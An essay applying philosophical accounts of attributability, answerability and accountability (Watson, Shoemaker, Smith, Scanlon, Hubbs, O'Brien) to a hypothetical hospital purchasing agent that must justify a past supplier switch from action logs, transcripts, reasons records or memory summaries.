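# Answerability and records: whether an agent can give its reasons by consulting a log of what it did

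## Reasons, records and three senses of responsibility

In moral philosophy, an agent is answerable for something it did when others can properly ask it to justify the act by giving its reasons. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, gives the example of a destroyed couch. If a puppy destroys it, you can scold and train the puppy, but it makes no sense to demand that it justify itself. It does make sense to demand this of a person, and the reply bears on how badly that person behaved. People usually reply from memory. AI agents that buy goods, write code or handle email typically begin each session with no memory of the last one, so they have to consult a record to give their reasons for what they did earlier.

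Suppose a hospital uses a language model as a purchasing agent, which places and cancels orders through the hospital's ordering system. One morning the agent cancels an order of infusion pumps (devices that feed drugs into a patient at a controlled rate) from supplier A and orders pumps from supplier B instead. Four days later a ward has no pumps and asks the agent why it switched suppliers. The agent remembers nothing of that morning, but it has a log with two entries: "09:14 cancelled order 318 (A); 09:15 placed order 319 (B)". The entries show what the agent did, which the ward had already worked out, but not why.

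### Three senses of responsibility

Philosophers use "responsible" in at least three senses, and the ward could have any of them in mind.

Attributability is the sense of responsibility in which an action reflects on the agent's character or commitments. If the agent has a long habit of putting discounts ahead of delivery dates, the ward can call the switch to B penny-pinching without needing a reply from the agent.

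An agent is responsible in the sense of answerability when others can properly ask it to justify what it did by giving its reasons. The ward asks for such a justification when it asks which advantages of B or drawbacks of A the agent thought made the switch worthwhile.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which an agent is open to resentment, sanction or similar responses for violating a demand. If the hospital forbids cancelling a clinical order before placing its replacement, the agent broke that rule by cancelling the order one minute before it placed the new one. Staff may be angry with it or take away its power to place orders.

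The division grew out of an argument in the 1990s. The philosopher Susan Wolf had attacked theories on which people are responsible for whatever flows from their "real self", meaning their deepest values or desires. Wolf complained that, on such theories, criticising someone for a bad act is like criticising a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes, a comparison Shoemaker (2020) retells in *Responsibility*. Gary Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that an act that comes from someone's values shows where that person stands on things that matter, and that judging them by it is not shallow. Watson called this kind of responsibility attributability. The other kind, accountability, arises because people also make demands on one another and respond harshly when others flout them. Harsh responses raise questions of fairness that a judgement of character does not. According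 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson allowed that this sort of blame might have to soften towards someone whose squalid circumstances had made the standards very hard to learn.

Fifteen years later, Shoemaker (2011) treated answerability as a separate sense of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. He argued that theories following T. M. Scanlon, which tie responsibility to an agent's judgements about reasons, had conflated attributability with answerability and neglected accountability. Two imagined marriages illustrate the difference between answerability and accountability. In one, a husband misses his wife's hints every year and brings her the flowers she likes least. She is disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In the other, the husband has had several affairs, and his wife swings a golf club at him. Smith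 (2012) retells both stories in a reply with the same title, but concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

In Shoemaker's scheme, each sense of responsibility requires a different capacity. Attributability requires a character, made up of cares and commitments. Accountability requires regard for others, which Shoemaker bases on empathy. Answerability requires judgement, the capacity to weigh considerations and so, in principle, to reply when someone asks "Why did you do that?" A person can have some of these capacities and lack others, which is why Shoemaker finds the three senses useful for thinking about people with psychological disorders who seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

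The three senses of responsibility also differ in the pump case. A run of past orders might be enough for the ward to call the agent careless, and a copy of the purchasing rules might be enough to show that it broke one. Neither would answer the ward's question, which on the usual view calls for reasons. *Answerability without reasons* argues instead that practices of holding people answerable are fundamentally about practical standards.

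### What "why" can ask for

Asking for reasons is still ambiguous, because it can mean asking for an explanation or for a justification. In Smith's example, somebody who asks "Why are you so short?" can only want an explanation, since nobody has to justify their height. Hubbs describes a man with a severe allergy who turns down bacon at breakfast and, when a friend asks why, mentions the allergy. His answer justifies the choice, since he avoided the bacon because he saw harm in eating it. Hubbs contrasts him with a man in a sneezing fit who, when asked why he is sneezing, replies that sneezing evolved to ward off pathogens. This man also names something good about what he is doing, but he doesn't justify it, because no thought of that benefit was guiding him.

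Most philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons from motivating ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives good grounds for adding explanatory reasons as a third kind. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent noticed it. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, including causes the agent never considered.

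A normative reason for an action can differ from the agent's motivating reason. That a tax on sugary drinks will cut child obesity may be a good reason to bring it in, and it may also be the finance minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason still exists, but she didn't act on it. Othello's killing of Desdemona shows how all three kinds of reason can differ. His motivating reason is that she has been unfaithful, which is false. The fact that he believes this explains the killing, but there is no normative reason for it.

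In the hospital case, suppose that supplier A had recalled this model of pump the week before because of a faulty alarm, and that the agent never saw the notice. The recall is a normative reason for cancelling order 318. Suppose also that the agent switched to B because B promised next-day delivery, which it could not provide. The agent's motivating reason is then that B would deliver the next day, and like Othello's reason, it is false. Finally, suppose that B was first on the list of suppliers, so the agent read B's offer first and never reached supplier C's. The order of the list then helps explain why the agent chose B, though the agent never considered that order.

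All of this could be true of one cancelled order, and someone who asks "Why did you do it?" could want to know any part of it. A pharmacist deciding whether to go back to A needs to know about the recall. An engineer who wants to prevent such mistakes will care more about the list. If the ward's staff are asking the agent to answer for what it did, they want it to give its motivating reason as something that counted in favour of the switch. The recall would be a better defence of the cancellation, but if the agent first saw the notice today and offered it as its reason, it would misrepresent why it cancelled the order, even though the argument for cancelling would be sound.

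### What the agent has left after four days

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called a harness, lets it act over many steps through tools such as email, databases or code. The harness sends the model some text, and the model replies with a request such as "cancel order 318". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends the text back to the model for the next step.

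The model's weights are the large set of numbers that training produced. They hold its general knowledge and habits. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so placing an order doesn't change them.

The context is the text the model can read at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its tool calls and its own output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training text. The company's largest context windows hold a million tokens. On the morning of the switch, the purchasing agent's context might have contained the stock list, the two suppliers' offers and the text of order 318.

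The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. This text goes into the context as the model writes it, so the model can use it when producing later words and tool calls. If the agent compared delivery dates in writing at 09:13, the comparison was in its context when it cancelled the order a minute later.

The model also computes internal states, layer by layer, from its weights and context, and uses them to choose each next token. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), these states keep a session coherent but do not persist into another one unless something exports them.

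When the session closes, the context and internal states disappear. The weights remain, but handling order 318 did not change them. Anthropic, in a post that VentureBeat quoted, said the main difficulty for agents on long jobs is that they work in separate sessions with no memory of the earlier ones. The ward's message arrives in a new context, so the model has no information from that morning unless somebody includes a record with the message.

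Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in the early GPT models to 200,000 and more, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this growth enlarged working memory without adding storage that lasts from one session to the next. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many systems that researchers have built to work around this problem. The most relevant here are stores outside the model, such as text files and databases, which people can inspect and correct.

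One exception is that developers can train new memories into a model's weights, and *Route to Remember* (2026) reports doing this with a user's stored facts. The trained-in memory did very well on recent material, so it might recall an order from four days ago. But it did worse as facts aged, and the model could not tell when a fact had never been in the record. On the ward, an agent with such a memory might therefore give a reason for the switch when nobody had stored one. The hospital's agent has no memory of this kind, so it can learn about 09:14 only from a record outside the model.

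### Four kinds of record

The hospital's two-line log is an action log, which records what the agent did and when, but not why. It would still be an action log if it also gave prices, quantities, the name of the account that authorised each step and the exact second of each click.

A full transcript is all the text the model took in and produced, in order. In the pump case, it would contain the suppliers' offers as the agent saw them, any reasoning it wrote, and both tool calls. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores something close to this, an append-only log of everything that happened in a session, kept outside the context window. The model can go back a few events before a given moment, or reread the context that preceded a particular action. With such a log, the purchasing agent could reread the events leading up to 09:14.

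Whether the agent would find its chain of thought in the log depends on what the developers kept. With older Claude models, Anthropic's interface removes earlier reasoning text from the conversation when a developer passes it back, while with newer ones the reasoning stays by default. A developer who stored only what remained in the conversation could have a transcript that looks complete but lacks the reasoning, which is the part the ward would want to check.

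A reasons record is an agent's note, made at the time of acting, of why it acted. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a detailed version. For each step, their agent records in separate fields its intent (why it chose the action), what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion changes its plan. They developed the idea at Oracle with an agent that diagnoses computer faults. In their main example, the agent is investigating failed database connections and checks a listener, the program that accepts incoming connections. Standard tools for saving an agent's state would keep the check and its result, "Node3: TNS-12541 no listener", but would have no separate field for why the agent looked there, although the model might have mentioned the reason in its text. In the pump example, a reasons record could be as short as "09:14 cancelled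 order 318 (A), because B promises delivery tomorrow". Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that, because the agent writes these entries about itself, it may give a plausible story instead of its actual reasons.

The last kind is a summary written to memory. Agents on long jobs run out of context, and a common remedy is to have the model summarize what has happened so far. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a procedure in which the model writes a summary once the conversation passes a set length, and the interface then drops the messages before the summary. Other summaries are notes for later sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of commands it has learned, patterns it has found and mistakes to avoid. When a new session starts, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first.

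A summary's usefulness depends on how well the model predicts what will matter later. Anthropic's engineers concede that this is hard to predict, and that the original messages can be recovered only if someone has stored them elsewhere. The purchasing agent might have noted "Moved pump order to B for faster delivery". It could just as easily have written "Pump order now with B", which, like the action log, omits the reason.

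The ward wants the agent itself to justify what it did by giving its motivating reason. The agent remembers nothing, but it can read these records. Which of them, if any, lets it answer?

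## The view that an agent can be answerable without remembering its reasons

People often forget why they did something, and others still ask them to justify it. A committee chair who turned down an application last spring may no longer remember what was wrong with it, but it still makes sense for the applicant to ask. Several philosophers' accounts of responsibility explain why. If they are right, the purchasing agent's lack of memory does not by itself excuse it from answering for order 318.

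### Judgement instead of memory

In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, Scanlon argued that moral criticism differs from an unwelcome description because it calls for a response, such as a justification, an explanation or an admission of fault. We can ask people "Why do you think you can treat me this way?" because intentions and decisions, unlike height and looks, depend on how a person assesses reasons. Scanlon also argued that someone who thinks of a past decision as their own thinks of it as having been sensitive to their assessment of the reasons at the time. The decision still depended on that assessment even if the person later forgets it.

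In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon put this in terms of judgment-sensitive attitudes, which a fully rational person would form on judging that there was enough reason for them and drop on judging that there was not. Beliefs and intentions are judgment-sensitive, while hunger is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Scanlon with the "attributionists", who think that if an act reflects attitudes like these, others can hold the person accountable for it, even if a bad upbringing shaped the person's character. Critics object that blame of this kind is little more than a negative evaluation of the person.

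Smith points out that Scanlon later backed away, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), from the idea that moral appraisal involves even an implicit demand for justification. Scanlon instead explained blame in terms of changes in a relationship. On that account, the ward might stop relying on the agent for clinical orders without asking it anything. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon says he now finds blame too broad a concept to start from and would rather ask what makes each particular moral reaction appropriate. The case for answerability without memory therefore rests mainly on Smith, who kept the demand for justification.

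Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, gives the fullest statement of what she calls the rational relations view. She recalls the yearly visits of her school's doctor, who always put her below average on the height chart and once failed her on a hearing test. The results mortified her, but nobody could reproach her for them. Calling someone selfish is different, because it challenges them to defend themselves or admit fault. From this contrast Smith argues as follows:

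1. To be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to moral appraisal because of it.
2. Moral criticism includes an implicit demand that the person justify the thing, or acknowledge fault if they can't.
3. Such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect the person's judgements about reasons.
4. So people are responsible for the things that reflect their judgements in this way.

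The argument doesn't mention choice, so Smith thinks that people are responsible for much that they never chose, including most of their beliefs and fears and even what they notice or overlook. Her opponents, the volitionalists, limit responsibility to what a person has chosen, directly or indirectly. Smith replies that people often make demands of each other that don't fit this limit, such as "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?"

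The words "in principle" matter because a demand for reasons can make sense even when nobody is entitled to make it. A person who has only been imprudent may owe nobody else an explanation, but is as responsible for that act as for an evil one. Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, also tests responsibility for non-moral conduct by whether it would make sense to ask for the person's justifying reasons. This helps in the hospital case, where the agent's only fault may be bad purchasing.

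### Smith's note on forgotten reasons

In a footnote to her 2012 reply to Shoemaker, Smith writes that a demand for justification can make sense even if the agent never consciously reflected on its reasons or doesn't remember them. It is enough that the agent had reasons at the time and that it is "reasonable to expect" the agent to defend them.

Smith does not require conscious reflection for answerability because she thinks people often treat something as a reason without being fully aware of it. Someone who sincerely holds egalitarian opinions may still treat an applicant's race as a reason not to hire them, and Smith thinks we can ask that person to justify the reaction. Shoemaker and an editor raised with her the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and construct their justifications afterwards. She answers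 that quick intuitions can still contain evaluations, but admits that no experiment has yet settled whether they do. Haidt's work also gives some support to her view about memory, because if people who remember an episode well still give reasons they constructed afterwards, accurately remembering one's reasons can hardly be a requirement for being answerable.

In the pump case as described, the agent cancelled the order because B promised next-day delivery, so Smith's first condition holds if language models make judgements about reasons, which some philosophers deny. But neither the ward nor the agent can confirm this from the action log. If the agent had meant to cancel order 381 and typed 318 by mistake, the log would contain the same two entries, but the agent would have had no reason for cancelling order 318 and would at most have to answer for carelessness. Smith can accept this because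 her conditions concern when a demand makes sense, not how anyone finds out. The ward still has a practical problem, since it does not know whether there is a reason to ask for.

Smith's second condition is harder to apply because "reasonable to expect" can mean two things. We can expect something because we predict it, as with a train due at six, or because someone owes it to us, as when we expect friends to keep their promises even if we doubt they will. If she meant a prediction, the purchasing agent would fail the condition, since nobody should predict that it will defend reasons it can't access.

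Smith's exchange with the philosopher Neil Levy suggests that she means the other kind of expectation. Levy had argued that someone who forgets a friend's birthday is responsible only if they could reasonably have done something to make remembering more likely. Smith answers that we expect friends to remember, not just to take steps that make remembering more likely. She adds that Levy's condition threatens a regress, because a person can also forget to take those steps. By the same reasoning, the hospital can expect an agent that buys clinical equipment to justify its orders, because doing so is part of the job. The agent can then meet Smith's condition even if it turns out to have no justification to offer.

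Smith could agree that the purchasing agent deserves leniency for answering badly and still insist that it was proper to ask for its reasons. Expecting an answer may seem unfair, because the people who built the system, not the agent, let its context disappear at the end of each session. A hospital that shredded a clerk's notes every evening could hardly complain when he failed to explain last week's orders. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, compares two people accused of the same wrong. One has lost all memory of it through no fault of his own, and his memory loss may count in mitigation or as evidence that he is unfit to stand trial. The other took a forgetting pill before he acted, and gets no such allowance. The agent resembles the first man, but mitigation reduces blame without removing responsibility, and a court can find someone unfit for trial without deciding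 that he has nothing to answer for.

Bernecker also observes that we hold people more accountable for harmful forgetting when they skipped the usual precautions, such as writing reminders. If the purchasing agent could write notes to a memory file and wrote only "Pump order now with B", it might have to answer for the poor note as well as the order.

Scanlon's account raises a more serious difficulty. He limited moral criticism to those with a capacity for "critically reflective, rational self-governance", and he thought that the reflection of anyone with this capacity has some coherence over time, so that earlier conclusions count in later thinking unless the person overrules them. A forgetful person has this capacity with some gaps. Without records, the purchasing agent has it only within a session, because nothing it concluded at 09:13 can affect what it thinks four days later.

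A defender of the view could reply that records make the connection. If the agent reads its earlier conclusions and takes them into account, they influence its later reflection much as remembered conclusions would. Records would then help to make the agent a proper target of criticism, as well as helping it reply. An action log does little for this purpose because it preserves what the agent did but not what it concluded.

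### "Why?" without an answer

Even if the ward's demand makes sense, the agent still has to find something to say. Hubbs approaches this problem through the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which examines the question "Why?" as people ask it about actions. One of her examples is a man pumping water into a house, unaware that someone has poisoned the water. He can say why he is moving the lever up and down. If someone asks why he is pumping poison into the house, he can reject the question, because he didn't know that he was.

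A petty thief can't reject the question in this way, because he knew that he was stealing. When asked why, he may say "I just felt like it" or "I don't know". He accepts that the question applies to him, but nothing he says justifies the theft, even by his own standards. Hubbs concludes that the thief is answerable even though he has no answer.

Hubbs argues that questioning somebody who has no answer can still have a point, because people have two aims in asking "Why?" Sometimes they want a report of the good that the person saw in the act, which the thief can't supply. At other times they want the person to defend the act or disavow it, a phrase Hubbs adapts from Smith. People disavow an intention by giving it up and an act in progress by stopping. A thief can't undo a theft, so he disavows it by admitting that it was not justified.

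Hubbs uses this point to defend Smith against two of Shoemaker's examples, a mother who still cares for her serial-killer son and a woman who still cares for an abusive ex-boyfriend. Both think their care is unwarranted, but neither can stop caring. Shoemaker denies that they are answerable, because on his account a demand for reasons presupposes that the person can give some. Hubbs replies that the women can still admit they have no justification, and that this is a way of disavowing an attitude they can't get rid of.

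An action log is enough for an agent to disavow an act in this sense. Even if the purchasing agent doesn't remember the morning of the switch, it can learn from the log that it cancelled order 318, look up what each supplier was offering, see that the ward has no pumps, and admit that the switch was a mistake.

Unlike the thief, though, the agent doesn't know what it thought it was doing. From the log it can accept the description "cancelled order 318", but the ward may ask why it left patients without pumps. It could reject that question if it didn't know that B's promise was false, as the man at the pump rejects the question about poison, but not if it had seen a warning that B was out of stock. The log doesn't record what the agent had read by 09:14, so "I didn't know" would be a guess.

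"I do not know" also means something different when the agent says it. The thief means that he had no reason worth mentioning, so he loses nothing by conceding that his theft was unjustified. The agent may have had a reason, perhaps a good one, that nobody can now recover. Suppose it cancelled the order because it had read that morning about the recall of A's pumps. If it disavowed the cancellation four days later, it would be giving up a sound decision, and the ward might go back to buying faulty pumps.

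### Answering for how the job was done

Lilian O'Brien, in *Answerability without reasons*, bases answerability on practical standards, meaning what a person has to do to carry out a decision. She argues that we are often asking about these standards when we ask people to answer for what they do. Someone making tea has to fill the kettle, switch it on and pour boiling water on the leaves. These steps are not reasons for making tea, and nobody weighs them against one another. An agent can recover practical standards from a log more easily than it can recover its reasons.

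In one of O'Brien's examples, Sorin tells Sada that he is taking the number 78 bus to town. The 78 and the 550 arrive together, he starts to board the 550, and she asks, "Don't you need to get on the 78?" O'Brien thinks Sada takes his intention for granted and is asking whether he is carrying it out properly, whereas on the usual view she is asking about his reasons for taking the 78. In another example, Sally is writing a syllabus late on the night before her first class. A friend objects that this takes days, and Sally replies that she has an old syllabus to rework. She answers the criticism without giving any reason for wanting a syllabus.

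O'Brien does not present this basic answerability as a kind of moral responsibility, since a person can be answerable in her sense merely for choosing a clumsy method. It still covers part of what went wrong with the pumps. If the agent meant to replace one order with another, it should have secured the new order before cancelling the old one. The log shows that it cancelled the old order first, so it can admit the error without knowing why it preferred B.

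To judge its steps in this way, though, the agent has to know what it was trying to do, because on O'Brien's account practical standards depend on the agent's intention. If it had set out to get rid of A's pumps for safety reasons and only then looked for another supplier, cancelling first would have been sensible. The two log entries are consistent with either intention. Adding the task to the log, as in "replace order 318", would make clear which one the agent had, even if the log didn't include its reasons.

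O'Brien concedes that some questions ask for reasons. If Sally's friend asks whether sleep isn't more important than the syllabus, Sally may reply that turning up without one would be too embarrassing. She could also reply "I'm the instructor", which O'Brien understands as a refusal to weigh the options, because her role has already settled the matter. The purchasing agent could likewise cite its role if the ward asked why it was buying pumps. But that role did not settle which supplier to buy from, so the ward is asking for reasons when it asks why the agent chose B over A.

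### Does disavowing count as answering?

The agent could try to defend the switch by citing facts that support it now, such as the recall of A's pumps. But the recall was not the agent's motivating reason unless the agent knew about it at 09:14.

Scanlon's account shows why a defence of this kind falls short. He says moral criticism raises three questions for a person: why they acted as they did, whether they still endorse those reasons, and whether they can defend the judgement that the reasons were adequate. The last two are about the reasons given in answer to the first, so an agent that can't answer the first can't answer the others either. It can ask only whether there was good reason to do what it did, which anyone with the log and the recall notice could answer. Smith's footnote leads to the same problem, because she expects the agent to defend the reasons it had.

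The agent could instead disavow the switch, which only requires judging that the switch was unjustified. Whether this counts as answering for the switch is open to dispute, and the best argument that it doesn't comes from Smith's own work. On her account, when we criticize people we ask them to reassess the judgements behind what they did, to change those judgements and sometimes to apologize for them. The purchasing agent doesn't know whether it put too much trust in B's promise, gave too little weight to A's record or never compared the two. It can say "I should not have switched", but it has no particular judgement to reassess, and it may make the same mistake again. Hubbs mentions in a footnote that Smith writes of disavowing judgements, and that he writes of disavowing actions because it is more straightforward. This simplification does little harm in the thief's case, since the thief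 knows that he took something because he felt like it. But it hides the main difficulty for an agent with only an action log, which is that the agent doesn't know which judgement to disavow.

In reply, a defender of Hubbs can point out that disavowing an act is more than judging it unjustified. A ward manager could make that judgement too, but only the agent can give up its claim to have acted properly. Once it has done so, it can't go on insisting that the order to B should stand. Friends also often accept "I don't know what I was thinking" as owning up to a cruel remark, although it identifies no mistaken judgement. Smith doesn't require people to be aware of the judgements they answer for, so she can't easily dismiss such an admission just because it is vague.

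This reply succeeds when no reason the agent might have had would have justified what it did. If the hospital forbids, without exception, cancelling a clinical order before a replacement is in place, no discount or delivery date could excuse the minute between 09:14 and 09:15, and the agent can disavow that breach from the log alone. But some reasons would have justified choosing supplier B and others would not, so if the agent simply disavows that choice, it claims to know more than it does. It can honestly say only that it finds no adequate justification in what it can read now, and that it can't tell whether it had one at the time. That admission lets the ward reverse the order, but the ward still doesn't know why the agent preferred B.

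## The view that answering takes the ability to say why one option beat another

Shoemaker holds that an answerable agent must be able to explain a preference, such as why it chose B over A. For Smith, an agent can be answerable for reasons it has forgotten, as long as it had some. Because Shoemaker ties answerability to what the agent can do, his account gives the hospital some reason to doubt that the purchasing agent is answerable for order 318 at all.

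### Demands for reasons as communication

In his 2011 paper, Shoemaker treated a demand for justification as an attempt to communicate, which is pointless unless the other party can respond. In a line that Hubbs quotes, such demands are "constrained by the actual capacities of their targets". A demand presupposes that "the agent as he is" can give reasons for the act or attitude.

Shoemaker used this premise to separate answerability from attributability. In his view, the serial killer's mother isn't answerable for her care, because it doesn't rest on any judgement that her son deserves it. But the care still reflects on her. Shoemaker thinks his own deepest attachments show who he is, although he has no reasons for them. When we call people cruel, generous or hopelessly romantic, we say something deeper than when we call them skinny, and it affects whether we want anything to do with them.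 He thinks we hold people responsible through such appraisals without asking them for reasons.

Smith doubts that the mother's care is free of reasons. A woman who gave her baby up for adoption at birth and had no further contact with him presumably wouldn't feel it. The care therefore seems to respond to a shared history, and Smith thinks such a history gives the mother reasons, even if they don't justify caring for a murderer. Shoemaker had anticipated this reply and answered that the history probably either explains the care without justifying it or plays no part in it. Smith admits she sees no way to settle the disagreement with examples.

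Haidt's view that people construct justifications for their moral judgements afterwards seems to favour Shoemaker. If the mother explains her care by describing her son's childhood, she may be composing that justification on the spot. Smith replies that a quick intuition can still contain an evaluation. Her reply relies on reading Haidt as denying only that deliberate, effortful reasoning produces most moral judgements.

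Smith's reply defends the claim that people are answerable, but it doesn't show that their answers are accurate. The exchange also shows a gap in Shoemaker's premise. If someone asked for reasons only had to be able to offer some, the purchasing agent would pass easily, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any order, and the mother would pass too. To exclude her, Shoemaker has to require an account of what she actually saw as reasons for her care, and if Haidt is right, people often can't give one.

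Shoemaker's other example is a man who fears spiders and sincerely believes that they are harmless. We criticise him as irrational, but he can't justify holding both attitudes, since nobody sees any merit in that. Shoemaker infers that he is responsible for his irrationality without being answerable for it. Smith thinks Shoemaker is wrong to treat the irrationality as something separate from the two attitudes. If somebody is responsible for despising people of another race and refusing to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. In the same way, the man answers for his irrationality by answering for the fear and the belief. Smith concedes that the cases differ, because contempt is objectionable by itself, whereas the man's fear and belief may be objectionable only in combination.

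Smith's stronger objection concerns appraisals of character. Shoemaker counts a feature as attributable to a person if it is central to their motivation and helps to explain how they act and feel where norms apply. Obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe depression both meet this test, yet most people don't hold anyone responsible for having them. Smith imagines someone calling Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, then taking the word back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. She concludes that "coward" was a criticism of Joe's judgement all along, and so presupposed that he was answerable.

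### One George or two

Shoemaker separated accountability from answerability with the two imagined marriages, each between a George and a Martha. In one, Martha blames George over the flowers, privately and without resentment. In the other, she blames him over the affairs, openly and with the aim of punishing him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable for the flowers, because he fails to live up to her hopes for the marriage, and accountable for the affairs, because they violate its minimal demands.

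Smith replies by changing the flower story. Suppose that Martha, exasperated, starts giving George the same tiepin every year, or tells him that she doesn't like carnations. Her blame is open and resentful, but George and his conduct have not changed. Smith sees no reason why Martha's reaction should determine which kind of responsibility he bears. The affairs deserve a harsher response because they are worse, but in both stories George answers for the judgements that his conduct reflects.

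This argument works well against the 2011 paper, which relied heavily on how the injured party responds. It works less well against Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, where the senses of responsibility differ because they concern different things about the wrongdoer: character, judgement, and regard for other people. Talbert's 2016 review of the book describes how Shoemaker argues from cases of people who seem to have one of these capacities but lack another. Some adults with high-functioning autism may be able to compare reasons well but have trouble feeling what others feel, which would make them answerable but not accountable. Smith could still say that regard for others consists of judgements about what their interests are worth. The dispute remains open, and Shoemaker wrote in 2020 that philosophers had no agreed way even to sort the competing theories of responsibility.

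### Why this instead of that

In the 2015 book, Shoemaker also argues that an answerable agent must have access to a "contrast class" of reasons, meaning the reasons for the alternatives to what it did, and must judge among them. Otherwise it would lack a quality of judgement that others can assess. Others can ask such an agent both what favoured the act and "Why did you F instead of not-F?", where F stands for any act.

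The comparison matters because an agent hasn't chosen one option over another unless it can see the merits of the rejected option as reasons. Shoemaker applies this to psychopaths. A man who hurts people for fun may be able to say what he liked about it. But if he can't see his victim's pain as any reason against hurting her, he never judged that the fun outweighed the pain, so he can't say why he preferred hurting her to leaving her alone. Shoemaker thinks we should feel disdain for the man's cruelty without disapproving of his judgement. Talbert finds this odd at first, since most people who call someone cruel disapprove partly because of how that person tends to judge.

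Shoemaker connects the contrast with regret, which is about "the road not taken". Regret makes sense only for an agent that could have recognised the reasons for choosing the other option.

In the pump case, a single reason may explain little of the agent's choice. "B promises delivery tomorrow" favours B, but whether it favours B over A depends on what A promised. If A could also have delivered the next day, the promise gives no reason to switch. Even if the promise explains why the agent chose B over A, it may not explain why it chose B over C, because C might have made the same promise at a lower price. The agent never reached C's offer, so the honest reply to "Why B instead of C?" would be "I didn't read C's offer", which explains the choice without defending it. The ward could then ask why the agent had stopped reading.

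### Being able to answer, in general and on the day

When Shoemaker writes about what an agent is capable of, he may mean a general ability to weigh reasons and report on them, or he may mean access to the reasons the agent weighed on a particular occasion. Similarly, a pianist on a train knows how to play the piano but can't play it there. If language models can weigh reasons at all, the purchasing agent still has the general ability four days later, as it shows whenever it compares two new offers. But it lost access to what it weighed at 09:13 when the session ended.

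Several of Shoemaker's remarks support the general meaning. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) describes answerable agents as able "in principle" to say why they did something. He argues that corporations are answerable because they can judge the worth of reasons, make decisions and carry them out. He says that this is all they need, and he doesn't add that they must have kept minutes of the meeting where they made the decision. He also denies answerability to some people with mild intellectual disabilities on the general ground that they have too much difficulty comparing the worth of reasons in the abstract.

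The 2011 paper suggests that a general ability to give reasons is not enough. The serial killer's mother is an ordinary adult who can give reasons for most of what she does. If that general ability were enough, she would be answerable for caring about her son, and Shoemaker would lose his main example of attributability without answerability. Smith even takes him to require that people be consciously aware of the judgements behind their attitudes and endorse them, which nobody can do with a judgement they have forgotten.

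But the mother's case doesn't quite settle the matter, because in Shoemaker's account she has no reasons to access. His verdict on her follows from a weaker condition, that an agent is answerable for something if it has the general ability to weigh reasons and the thing came from using that ability. The mother fails this condition because her care didn't come from weighing anything. The purchasing agent meets it if it compared the suppliers before cancelling the order, even if it can't now say what it concluded.

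Shoemaker would do better to adopt this weaker condition, because responsibility for a decision shouldn't depend on whether a record or memory of it is available. If answerability required access, the agent would stop being answerable when its session closed, become answerable again when an engineer found the transcript, and stop once more if the engineer deleted it. A person could escape having to answer by taking Bernecker's forgetting pill.

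But if the agent is answerable under the weaker condition and has no access to its reasons, it can't answer the ward's demand with reasons, and Shoemaker called such demands pointless. He could accept this by separating whether the agent is answerable for the switch from whether there is any point in asking it today, which the 2011 paper treated as one question. This is easier in his later work, where an agent is answerable if its judgements are open to approval and disapproval, because people disapprove of dead politicians' decisions without expecting a reply. Talbert similarly uses blame of the dead to argue that some moral anger doesn't aim at communication. But people can't fairly disapprove of a judgement without knowing what it was, and the ward doesn't know what the agent's was.

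### What each sense can draw from a bare log

The two entries for 09:14 and 09:15 reveal almost nothing about the agent's character, since either a careful or a careless buyer might switch supplier once. A longer log could reveal more. Shoemaker allows that corporations are attributable to some degree because they "manifest commitments across time", although they lack the emotional side of character. Suppose the hospital's log covers 2,000 orders, with prices, and staff compare it with the suppliers' price lists for the same dates. If the agent took the cheapest offer in 1,900 cases, including many in which delivery was late, the staff have evidence of a settled preference for low prices.

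The hospital's staff have to rule out other sources of the pattern before they call the agent mean. The purchasing rules may have told it to take the lowest price, or the ordering software may have listed the cheapest offer first and the agent took whatever was at the top. As in Smith's example of Joe, staff who had called the agent a penny-pincher would have reason to take the word back if they learned that the software had hidden every other offer. Shoemaker makes a related allowance for some people with depression, whose attitudes form a pattern that doesn't reflect what they care about. A log of completed orders can't separate these explanations, however long it is, but the hospital could test them by changing the order of the list and watching what the agent buys. If the hospital switched to a different model halfway through the year, it would also have to divide the log at that date,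 since the two halves might show different characters.

Even a well-supported claim about the agent's character wouldn't explain order 318. A buyer who nearly always takes the cheapest pump may have paid extra this once to get one quickly. Shoemaker accepts that a person can be answerable for a whim that reveals nothing about their character, so answerability doesn't depend on whether an act fits the person's habits.

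The log shows that the agent gave up A and took B, so the question "Why B instead of A?" applies to what it did. But the log contains only the options the agent took, so it doesn't show whether the agent considered keeping A's order and adding a smaller one from B, waiting until the afternoon, or asking the ward how soon it needed the pumps. More entries of the same kind would add more choices, but not the alternatives to them. Adding the suppliers' offers would let a reader work out what could have favoured B, but not which of those advantages the agent compared. To show that, a record would have to include the options the agent rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

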